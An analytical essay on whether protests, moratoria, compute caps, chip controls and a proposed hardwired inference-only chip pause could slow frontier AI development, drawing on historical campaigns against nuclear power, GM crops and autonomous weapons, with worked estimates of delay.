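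In a longer study, *Go Mobilize*, Harrison asks whether the GM protests suggest that protesters could get the United States to pause AI unilaterally. Europe's experience is an imperfect guide because Europe mostly refused a technology that American companies were already selling elsewhere, whereas an American pause would have to stop the leading developers at home.

### The nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, wrote its founding document in 1980. Like the promise that Stop the AI Race wants from AI companies, the freeze would have required each side to stop only if the other did too.

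The nuclear freeze campaign became far larger than any AI movement so far. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982. Several million people signed petitions, voters in nine states approved the freeze, and the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution for it in 1983. But the Senate set aside a similar one, and the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe that November. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a candidate who supported it. The number of nuclear warheads in the world kept growing until 1986.

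The campaign may still have influenced negotiations. Harrison recounts that Reagan first suggested the protesters had been manipulated by the Soviets, and later told them "I'm with you". In 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish all nuclear weapons, which is fairly direct evidence that he was thinking about domestic opinion. Harrison estimates that protests made Reagan's shift 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, but the treaties of 1987 and 1991 only 5 to 15 points more likely.

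His lower estimate for the treaties makes sense because Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in 1985, when the freeze campaign was already fading. Reagan had also proposed removing a whole class of missiles from Europe in November 1981, before the campaign peaked, though large protests had begun in Europe by then. Reagan's admirers instead credit his military build-up with getting the Soviets to negotiate. Each of these explanations could be partly right.

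Congress limited the MX, a new land-based missile, to 50, partly because nobody could agree where to put it. Meanwhile, the navy developed a submarine-launched missile that could hit many of the same targets. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted until 2019, and the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

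Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets by themselves once someone switches them on. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in early 2013. By the end of that year, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. The campaign wants to ban those that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

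The campaign against killer robots has not won a treaty after 13 years. The landmine and cluster-munition campaigns each won one about five years after their supporters formed an international coalition. In 2020 Belfield thought the killer-robots campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the other two at the same stage, but that has turned out to be too optimistic.

Campaigners had hoped for a breakthrough in November 2026, when the convention held its five-yearly review conference in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, and government experts had already agreed on what an instrument might contain. Around 100 countries supported binding rules. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that the United States, Russia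 and Israel opposed them. All 128 members have to agree to any decision, so a single country could block the mandate, even though 163 states had supported a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations.

At the conference, states agreed to two more years of work on an instrument. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

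The campaign against autonomous weapons did much to start the talks, but there is little sign that the talks have slowed the weapons' development. Armies also have a growing reason to want these weapons. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that can finish an attack alone still works when that happens. Employees got Google to leave Project Maven, but other contractors took over the work.

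Some observers want to move the negotiations outside the convention, as the landmine campaigners did. Willing countries could then write a treaty without Russia's consent. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five countries near Russia began leaving it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might not bind the countries that matter most.

### What helped the successful campaigns

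Five conditions recur in these cases, though none of the campaigns had all of them in every country.

| Technology | Few, visible sites | Needs public money or permits | Weak commercial demand | Substitute available | Triggering accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American supersonic airliner | Yes | Money | Partly | Slower jets | No |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Permits, often money | In the United States after 1973 | Coal and gas | Yes |
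| GM crops in Europe | Test fields only | Permits | Yes | Ordinary crops | Only an unrelated one |
| Nuclear weapons in the 1980s | Partly | Money | No market, but strong state demand | No | No |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Money | Strong military demand | Partly | No |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Permits for data centres | No | Partly | Break-ins in 2026 |

The campaigns that clearly slowed a technology all opposed one that had a substitute. Airlines had slower jets, utilities could burn coal, and farmers could plant ordinary seed. The two campaigns against weapons faced governments that feared a rival would get ahead. There are too few cases to tell whether the substitutes or the absence of a military rivalry mattered more.

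The airliner's dependence on public money helped its opponents because Congress could stop paying. Congress also votes on weapons funding every year, but that helped the freeze campaign much less because the government wanted the weapons for itself.

Weak demand makes it especially hard to credit the movements with slowing a technology. AI Impacts considers weak demand the biggest reason to doubt its own examples of restraint. A country may lose billions by giving up a technology, but if no company could have collected that money, nobody had much reason to fight for the technology. Replacing coal with nuclear power, for example, improves public health for millions of people without making a utility much richer.

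Requiring permits can slow a technology because people blame an official who approves something that goes wrong, but rarely one who refuses something that would have gone well. AI Impacts thinks this helps explain why medical ethics boards have approved so few trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. If Congress gave a regulator the power to approve new AI systems, as the Sanders-Casar bill would, the same incentives could slow AI more than the law's wording suggests.

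An accident can help a movement slow a technology, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Opponents of the supersonic airliner won without one, and Three Mile Island did little to slow reactor construction in France.

### Which of these conditions apply to AI

AI companies need large sites to train frontier models, and local opponents have already stopped some data centres. But a nuclear reactor is easy to recognise, while AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may be difficult to tell apart from one updating a search engine.

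Companies pay for frontier models mostly with private money, so AI lacks the dependence on public funding that ended the American airliner project. Companies need permission to build data centres, but in most places they don't need it to train a model. Demand is also strong. AI Impacts expected companies to capture more of AI's value than they could with nuclear power, and the hundreds of billions of dollars they now spend each year suggest that they expect the same.

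Harrison saw no obvious substitute for frontier models in 2023. The lack of a substitute matters less for ordinary users, because a pause on training larger models would leave them with the ones they already use. By contrast, Germans who gave up nuclear power had to get their electricity from somewhere else. But an existing model is not an adequate substitute for a company or army that fears its rival will have a better one.

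AI has had accidents of its own in the break-ins of summer 2026. They didn't cause deaths on the scale of Chernobyl and are closer to Three Mile Island, which caused far more fear than injury.

Timing is another difference. Harvard researchers studying how to cool the Earth with reflective particles planned a balloon test in Sweden that would not have released any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups asked for the test to be cancelled, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold. Harrison thinks the protest made the cancellation 30 to 60 percentage points more likely. Universities are easier to embarrass than companies that have already invested billions, and this technology was at an early stage. He concludes that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities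 had a larger role in the research.

Slowing AI as much as earlier movements slowed other technologies might not be enough. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a movement that stops half of all planned plants removes about half the danger. AI Impacts notes that a single AI system could pose a global risk. If so, stopping most developers would help much less.

### Why successes are easier to find

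People remember the technologies that movements stopped, and researchers who look for such cases tend to find them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* searches for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. Its companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three cases that the group had investigated by October 2023 and about a dozen, including GM crops, that it considered plausible but had not studied. Searching for cases of restraint is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but not how often it happens.

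Studying only successful movements can also make a condition look more important than it is. Suppose 100 movements oppose a technology and ten succeed. Eight of the ten successful movements had an accident to point to, as did 72 of the 90 that failed. The share is 80 per cent in both groups, so accidents made no difference. Someone who studied only the successes would see that most followed an accident and could wrongly conclude that accidents help.

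Comparing countries that had the same technology partly avoids this problem, because it includes movements that failed. Opponents of nuclear power lost in France, and opponents of GM crops lost in the United States, where nearly all soya is now genetically modified. Kolb's comparison of 18 countries is the best example. Nobody seems to have counted failures across technologies in general, as Gethin and Pons did for protests. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled a long list of possible cases of restraint and rated how well each applies to advanced AI, but he calls the ratings subjective.

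Short-lived restrictions are also easy to forget. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some genetic engineering research at Harvard and MIT. It let the work resume early the next year, and the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Successes can be overlooked too, because opponents may have stopped some technologies before they became famous.

Harrison's percentages need similar caution. Each is the probability of an event with the protests minus its probability without them, so it measures how much the protests changed the odds rather than their share of the credit. If Germany had an 80 per cent chance of a phase-out with protests and a 60 per cent chance without them, the figure would be 20 points. Nobody can observe the second probability. Harrison discloses that he spent only a few hours on each case and that he has taken part in AI protests. He wrongly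 states that Italy never introduced nuclear power; it ran four reactors and closed the last in 1990. His highest estimate, 40 to 70 points, is for Britain's climate policies in 2019, although ministers had asked for a review of the country's target before Extinction Rebellion's public launch.

His estimates are lowest for nuclear weapons programmes and international agreements, which most resemble a global pause on AI. He gives protests 1 to 15 points for Sweden's decision not to build a bomb and 5 to 15 for Kazakhstan's decision to give up the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. He gives protests 1 to 10 points for the stricter 1990 international rules on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. By then DuPont, a leading producer, expected to make money from the substitutes.

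## Whether a restriction would slow AI development

A movement could win a strict law and still slow AI development very little. Companies make frontier models more capable by using more compute, by finding better algorithms and, increasingly, by having existing models do part of the research. Most rules that campaigners want directly restrict only one of these, and companies can partly compensate with the others.

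### What each rule would restrict

Compute is the easiest input to restrict because it depends on scarce chips and very large data centers. Better algorithms are harder to restrict because they spread when researchers change jobs or publish papers. AI's own contribution to research happens inside companies, where outsiders can't see it, but it runs on chips that inspectors could count.

| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves alone |
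|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Growth in compute | Existing data centres, better algorithms |
| Ban on training above a compute threshold | The largest training runs | Smaller runs, and letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers |
| Waiting period before a new model helps with research | AI's contribution to research | Larger training runs, human research |
| Cap on the share of compute used for research | Training and experiments | Growth in total compute |
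| Chip export controls | Compute in other countries | Compute at home |
| Licence to train or release a model | Whatever the regulator makes a condition | Everything else |

Training thresholds are based on the assumption that the most capable models come from the largest training runs. But companies have found other ways to improve a model, such as teaching it to reason at length before it answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that if those methods become dominant, laws based on training compute could lose their effect just as the risk rises. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once a company has trained a dangerous model, only limits on running it will help.

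A licensing regulator could in principle restrict everything, but it might act too late to affect the pace of AI development. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The company had to disable them for everyone, but it had already trained them.

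### A worked example

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- or fivefold a year. Its researchers also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months (with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold gain each year.

Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15 times a year. If a restriction cuts the growth of training compute to 2 times a year, effective compute grows only 6 times. Because growth compounds, we need logarithms to find how long a year's worth of progress would now take:

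ln 15 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.5 years

So progress that would otherwise take 12 months would take about 18 under the restriction. It would take about 30 months if training compute stopped growing completely and algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

Suppose AI speeds up research, so that algorithms become 6 times as efficient each year. Effective compute would grow 30 times a year without the restriction and 12 times with it, so a year's progress would take about 16 months (ln 30 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 1.37 years). The restriction would still slow progress, but growth of 12 times a year is not much slower than the original 15, so AI's help would have cancelled most of the slowdown the campaigners won. The assumption is plausible because it makes algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is within METR's range for Anthropic's recent acceleration.

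The example leaves out several important factors. One is that companies need compute to find better algorithms, because they test ideas by training models. In this respect, the example probably understates the effect of a restriction. If slower compute growth also reduced algorithmic gains from 3 times a year to 2, a year's progress would take about 23 months rather than 18.

It overstates the effect in the first months, because companies could divert existing capacity to training. But they may have little to divert. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates its proposal with a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute to make models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. If that company stopped serving customers, it would have only 30 per cent more compute for research, which is about two months' growth at the current rate. Data centres already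 under construction would probably matter more than diverted capacity.

The calculation also assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. That has been a reasonable approximation, but it could fail if AI starts doing most of the research by itself.

### Where the blocked work would go

Leakage reduces the delay by more than the share of the restriction that leaks. Suppose a restriction is meant to cut compute growth from 5 times a year to 2, but companies recover half of the lost growth elsewhere, so compute grows 3.5 times a year. A year's progress then takes about 14 months instead of 18, which cuts the delay by two-thirds, from six months to two.

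A county ban would probably displace the most data centre construction, but a national moratorium would also push companies abroad, mostly to countries that can connect them to electricity quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips Robins et al.) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and finds that speed matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. But those countries would also need American chips, which Washington could refuse to export.

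Work can also move between companies. If a law exempts small developers, researchers may leave large companies to join them. Such moves would offset less of the delay at the frontier than elsewhere, because few organisations could take over the largest training runs. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*) that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Europe's refusal to grow GM crops did little to stop farmers elsewhere from planting them, but those farmers didn't need resources on that scale.

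### The China argument

Chinese companies wouldn't have to obey an American restriction. Their models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI finding cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* In the first worked example, a restricted company makes about eight months of progress in each calendar year. If Chinese labs kept their present speed, they would gain about four months on it each year and catch up in less than two years.

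People who make this argument think it matters a great deal which country leads in AI. An authoritarian government with the best AI could use it to strengthen its army, break into other countries' computers and watch its own citizens. The United States would meanwhile lose much of its influence over how the world regulates AI, since nobody has to accept conditions from a country that is behind. Slowing down might not make AI safer, because the most dangerous stage of development would then take place at companies that American regulators can't inspect. This is partly why Amodei opposes a pause.

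Some people who fear extinction from AI accept this argument against unilateral measures. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* supports a treaty against superintelligence but argues that a construction ban in one country would not slow China. If someone is going to build powerful AI, the author would prefer that it be a lab with alignment researchers in a country with a free press.

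The weakest assumption in this argument is that Chinese labs would keep their pace if American labs slowed down. Chinese labs learn a lot from American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. They can also copy methods that American labs have already proved, or wait until expensive training data gets cheaper. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have to do more of the early work themselves.

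ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much distillation helps the Chinese labs. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about half of that. The 13 months look reasonable, since at the growth rate in the worked example, 16 times the compute gives a lead of slightly more than a year (ln 16 ÷ ln 15). The share made up by distillation is much less certain because the evidence is scarce.

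AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reaches a similar conclusion. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The group wants AI to slow down, so it has a reason to prefer a longer estimate. But even a year is not all that reassuring, because half of it would be gone if a new administration took six months to design the rules for restarting.

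American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data others can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences keep working, the American lead should grow. But Chinese labs would also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

### Chip controls and talks with Beijing

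The United States could also slow China directly by restricting its supply of chips. It has controlled exports of advanced chips since 2022, and many Chinese labs responded by renting chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 Washington said data centres would need a licence to rent Chinese clients more than a set amount of computing power. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the combined restrictions amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Korea Times, 2026).

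The controls may have less effect in the longer term. Alibaba says it is training its next generation of models on chips it designed itself, and the new restrictions give other Chinese companies a stronger reason to do the same. Washington may also enforce the rules inconsistently. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group considers a middle path more likely than either bargaining with China over the controls or enforcing them strictly.

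Chip controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while denying it chips. Beijing called his plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). That reaction is understandable, since China would have to trust a partner that is trying to keep it behind. A supporter could answer that China has more reason to negotiate if it is losing the AI race.

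The two governments have agreed on much more modest measures. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. *Axios* reported that the two countries also agreed to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. Both governments evidently see some shared interest in controlling AI, because neither would want a swarm of AI agents attacking its banks. But Nautilus notes that both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, and even Amodei concedes that a limit each side can verify may be out of reach, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026).

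Supporters of slowing AI disagree about whether the United States should wait for a deal with China before slowing down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants American companies to pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and that Washington has ways to manage the risk from China. But josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, uses game theory to explain why a unilateral slowdown wouldn't work, and reviews ways the two governments could check on each other.

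### The hardwired pause

The most detailed recent plan for a verifiable pause relies on a new kind of chip. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Krueger, proposed that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which would run existing models but lack the operations needed for efficient training. Some could have a single approved model built into their circuits. People could keep using AI, but even someone who stole thousands of these chips couldn't use them to build a better model.

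The plan depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the researchers. ASML gets its mirrors from a single German supplier.

Until the new chips replaced the old ones, governments would have to register existing chips and check that nobody was training with them. Krueger says the group's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Fithian says this is possible because AI chips cost so much that companies record them in their accounts and claim them against tax. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* points out that large data centres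 are also hard to hide, because they give off so much heat and draw so much power that satellites can find them.

Governments could also make chips report where they are. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a system in which trusted servers around the world send a signal to a chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Critics worry about privacy and security, and compare such schemes to the Clipper Chip, a controversial American government proposal from the 1990s.

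Nobody outside the group seems to have published a detailed criticism of the plan, but other evidence casts doubt on the 99.9 per cent figure. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. If the world had 10 million such chips, governments that found 99.9 per cent of them would miss only 10,000, so they would have to find nearly all the chips that smugglers had already hidden from American officials. *The Closing Window* (2026), published two months before the plan, also judged that tracking chips already sold would be considerably harder than tracking new ones.

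China could make this much easier by looking for the smuggled chips itself, since they are mostly hidden from Washington rather than from Beijing. The plan therefore needs Chinese cooperation. Krueger writes that it would work without requiring trust in China, but his co-author Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that the group studied only a case where both governments want to pause. These claims are compatible, because two governments that distrust each other can still sign an agreement if each can check the other's compliance, but China would first have to want an agreement.

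Better algorithms are a more serious problem for a pause of ten years or more. If they became 3 times as efficient every year, after ten years a company could train a model like Astra with about 59,000 times less compute. Two chips could then handle a training run that once took 100,000. Algorithms would surely improve more slowly if nobody could run large experiments, but even at 1.5 times a year, 1,700 chips would be enough, and they would fit in one ordinary building. *Is a pause enforceable?* investigates whether every such policy has a breakdown point, where training runs become too small to catch. The hardwired-pause researchers accept that how long their pause could last depends on the pace of these gains.

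They also acknowledge that leaders in Washington and Beijing might lose patience, and that the companies whose models the chips can run might become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. *AI pause will likely backfire* objects more broadly that global enforcement of any pause would unacceptably increase the risk of a permanent world tyranny. A register of data-centre chips is far from tyranny, but under this plan some authority would decide which AI models people may use, and that authority might not be easy to abolish after the pause.

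### Published estimates of the delay

| Policy | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Companies may use at most 15 per cent of their compute to make models more capable, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion comes a year later | Larsen and Dean |
| The United States slows down alone | At most a year or so | AI Futures Project |
| The United States and China slow down together | Years, potentially decades | AI Futures Project |
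| Hardwired pause | A decade or more | Mint |

All four estimates in the table come from people who propose the policies. Larsen and Dean published theirs on the AI Futures Project's blog, so the estimates represent the views of two groups and are not independent. There seem to be no comparable estimates for local data-centre bans or the Sanders-Casar bill.

Larsen and Dean define their delay by the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does most AI research and capability rises extremely fast. In the worked example, cutting the share of compute for this research from 64 per cent to 15 would leave a company with about a quarter as much compute for it, a loss equal to about six months' progress. Their estimate is a year, and the rest may come from a feedback effect, in which weaker models contribute less to the research that produces the next ones. They think even a year would most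 likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

Compute caps need someone to check that companies comply. Larsen and Dean would require companies to disclose how they use their compute and have an independent auditor verify the disclosures. The AI Futures Project would also require safety research to be public, because regulators would struggle to distinguish it from work that makes models more capable. A company has little reason to disguise capabilities work as safety research if its competitors can read the results.

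The group also suggests that companies should do AI research only with models they finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. Either rule would have a large effect only if AI turns out to be very good at improving itself. People who doubt that self-improvement will be fast therefore have less reason to oppose a waiting period than a compute cap, which would slow research whether or not they are right.

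The Institute for Progress is less committed to slowing AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. They recommend preparing for a slowdown now by improving verification and extending the American lead over China. If AI research then became automated enough to pose severe risks, they would want companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing AI.

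### A jump after the pause

Companies might save up compute during a pause and use it all when the pause ends. If governments banned frontier training for two years while the stock of chips kept growing 5 times a year, companies would end the pause with 25 times as much compute as before. Even if nobody had found a better algorithm, their first large training runs would recover about 14 months of progress (ln 25 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.2 years). The two-year pause would then have delayed AI by only about ten months, and much of the missed progress would arrive at once, leaving little time to study the models in between.

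The AI Futures Project calls the unused compute "dry tinder" and thinks it could set off very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed. Its plan for such an agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard.

The stock of chips probably wouldn't grow as fast during a pause, though, because companies that can't train new models have less reason to buy chips. Companies also couldn't use 25 times as much compute well on their first attempt. Training at a new scale tends to reveal problems, and engineers usually learn to solve them by increasing compute gradually. Governments could require gradual increases by raising a training threshold in steps.

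There isn't much history to learn from. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog expected few technologies to jump ahead after a pause, because progress in most of them depends on research into the technology itself. The commenter thought AI might be an exception because it may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models.

The hardwired pause avoids most of this problem, because inference-only chips would be of little use for training when the pause ended. An ordinary ban on training is much more exposed to it. A data-centre moratorium is less exposed than a training ban, because it directly limits the stock of compute.

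### What delay would cost

Delay also harms people if AI would have cured diseases or made poor countries richer. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. This argument doesn't appeal only to investors. Amodei trained as a biologist and went into AI largely because he hoped it would speed up medical research.

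Reed argues in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that existing models could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, but he adds that this will take more data centres. A moratorium on building them could therefore prevent many of AI's benefits while doing little to stop algorithms from improving. A cap on research compute would instead slow AI development and might speed up adoption, because more compute would go to customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share that serves customers rises from 19 per cent to 51.

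Existing models may not be good enough to make the largest medical discoveries, so a pause would still delay some medical progress. Supporters of a pause think this loss is worth accepting because AI might kill everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay that led to 6 million deaths would still save lives overall, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. The AI Futures Project thinks regulation could reduce the risk by far more than that. In an example it describes as highly uncertain, risk-based limits reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75 per cent to around 40 per cent.

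People who consider extinction almost impossible will reject that example, but so might people who take the danger seriously and doubt that a delay would reduce it. If companies spent the extra year improving their products and governments spent it arguing, the danger would remain, and the patients who died in the meantime would have gained nothing. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. If so, a one-year delay would help mainly by giving governments time to negotiate a longer pause.
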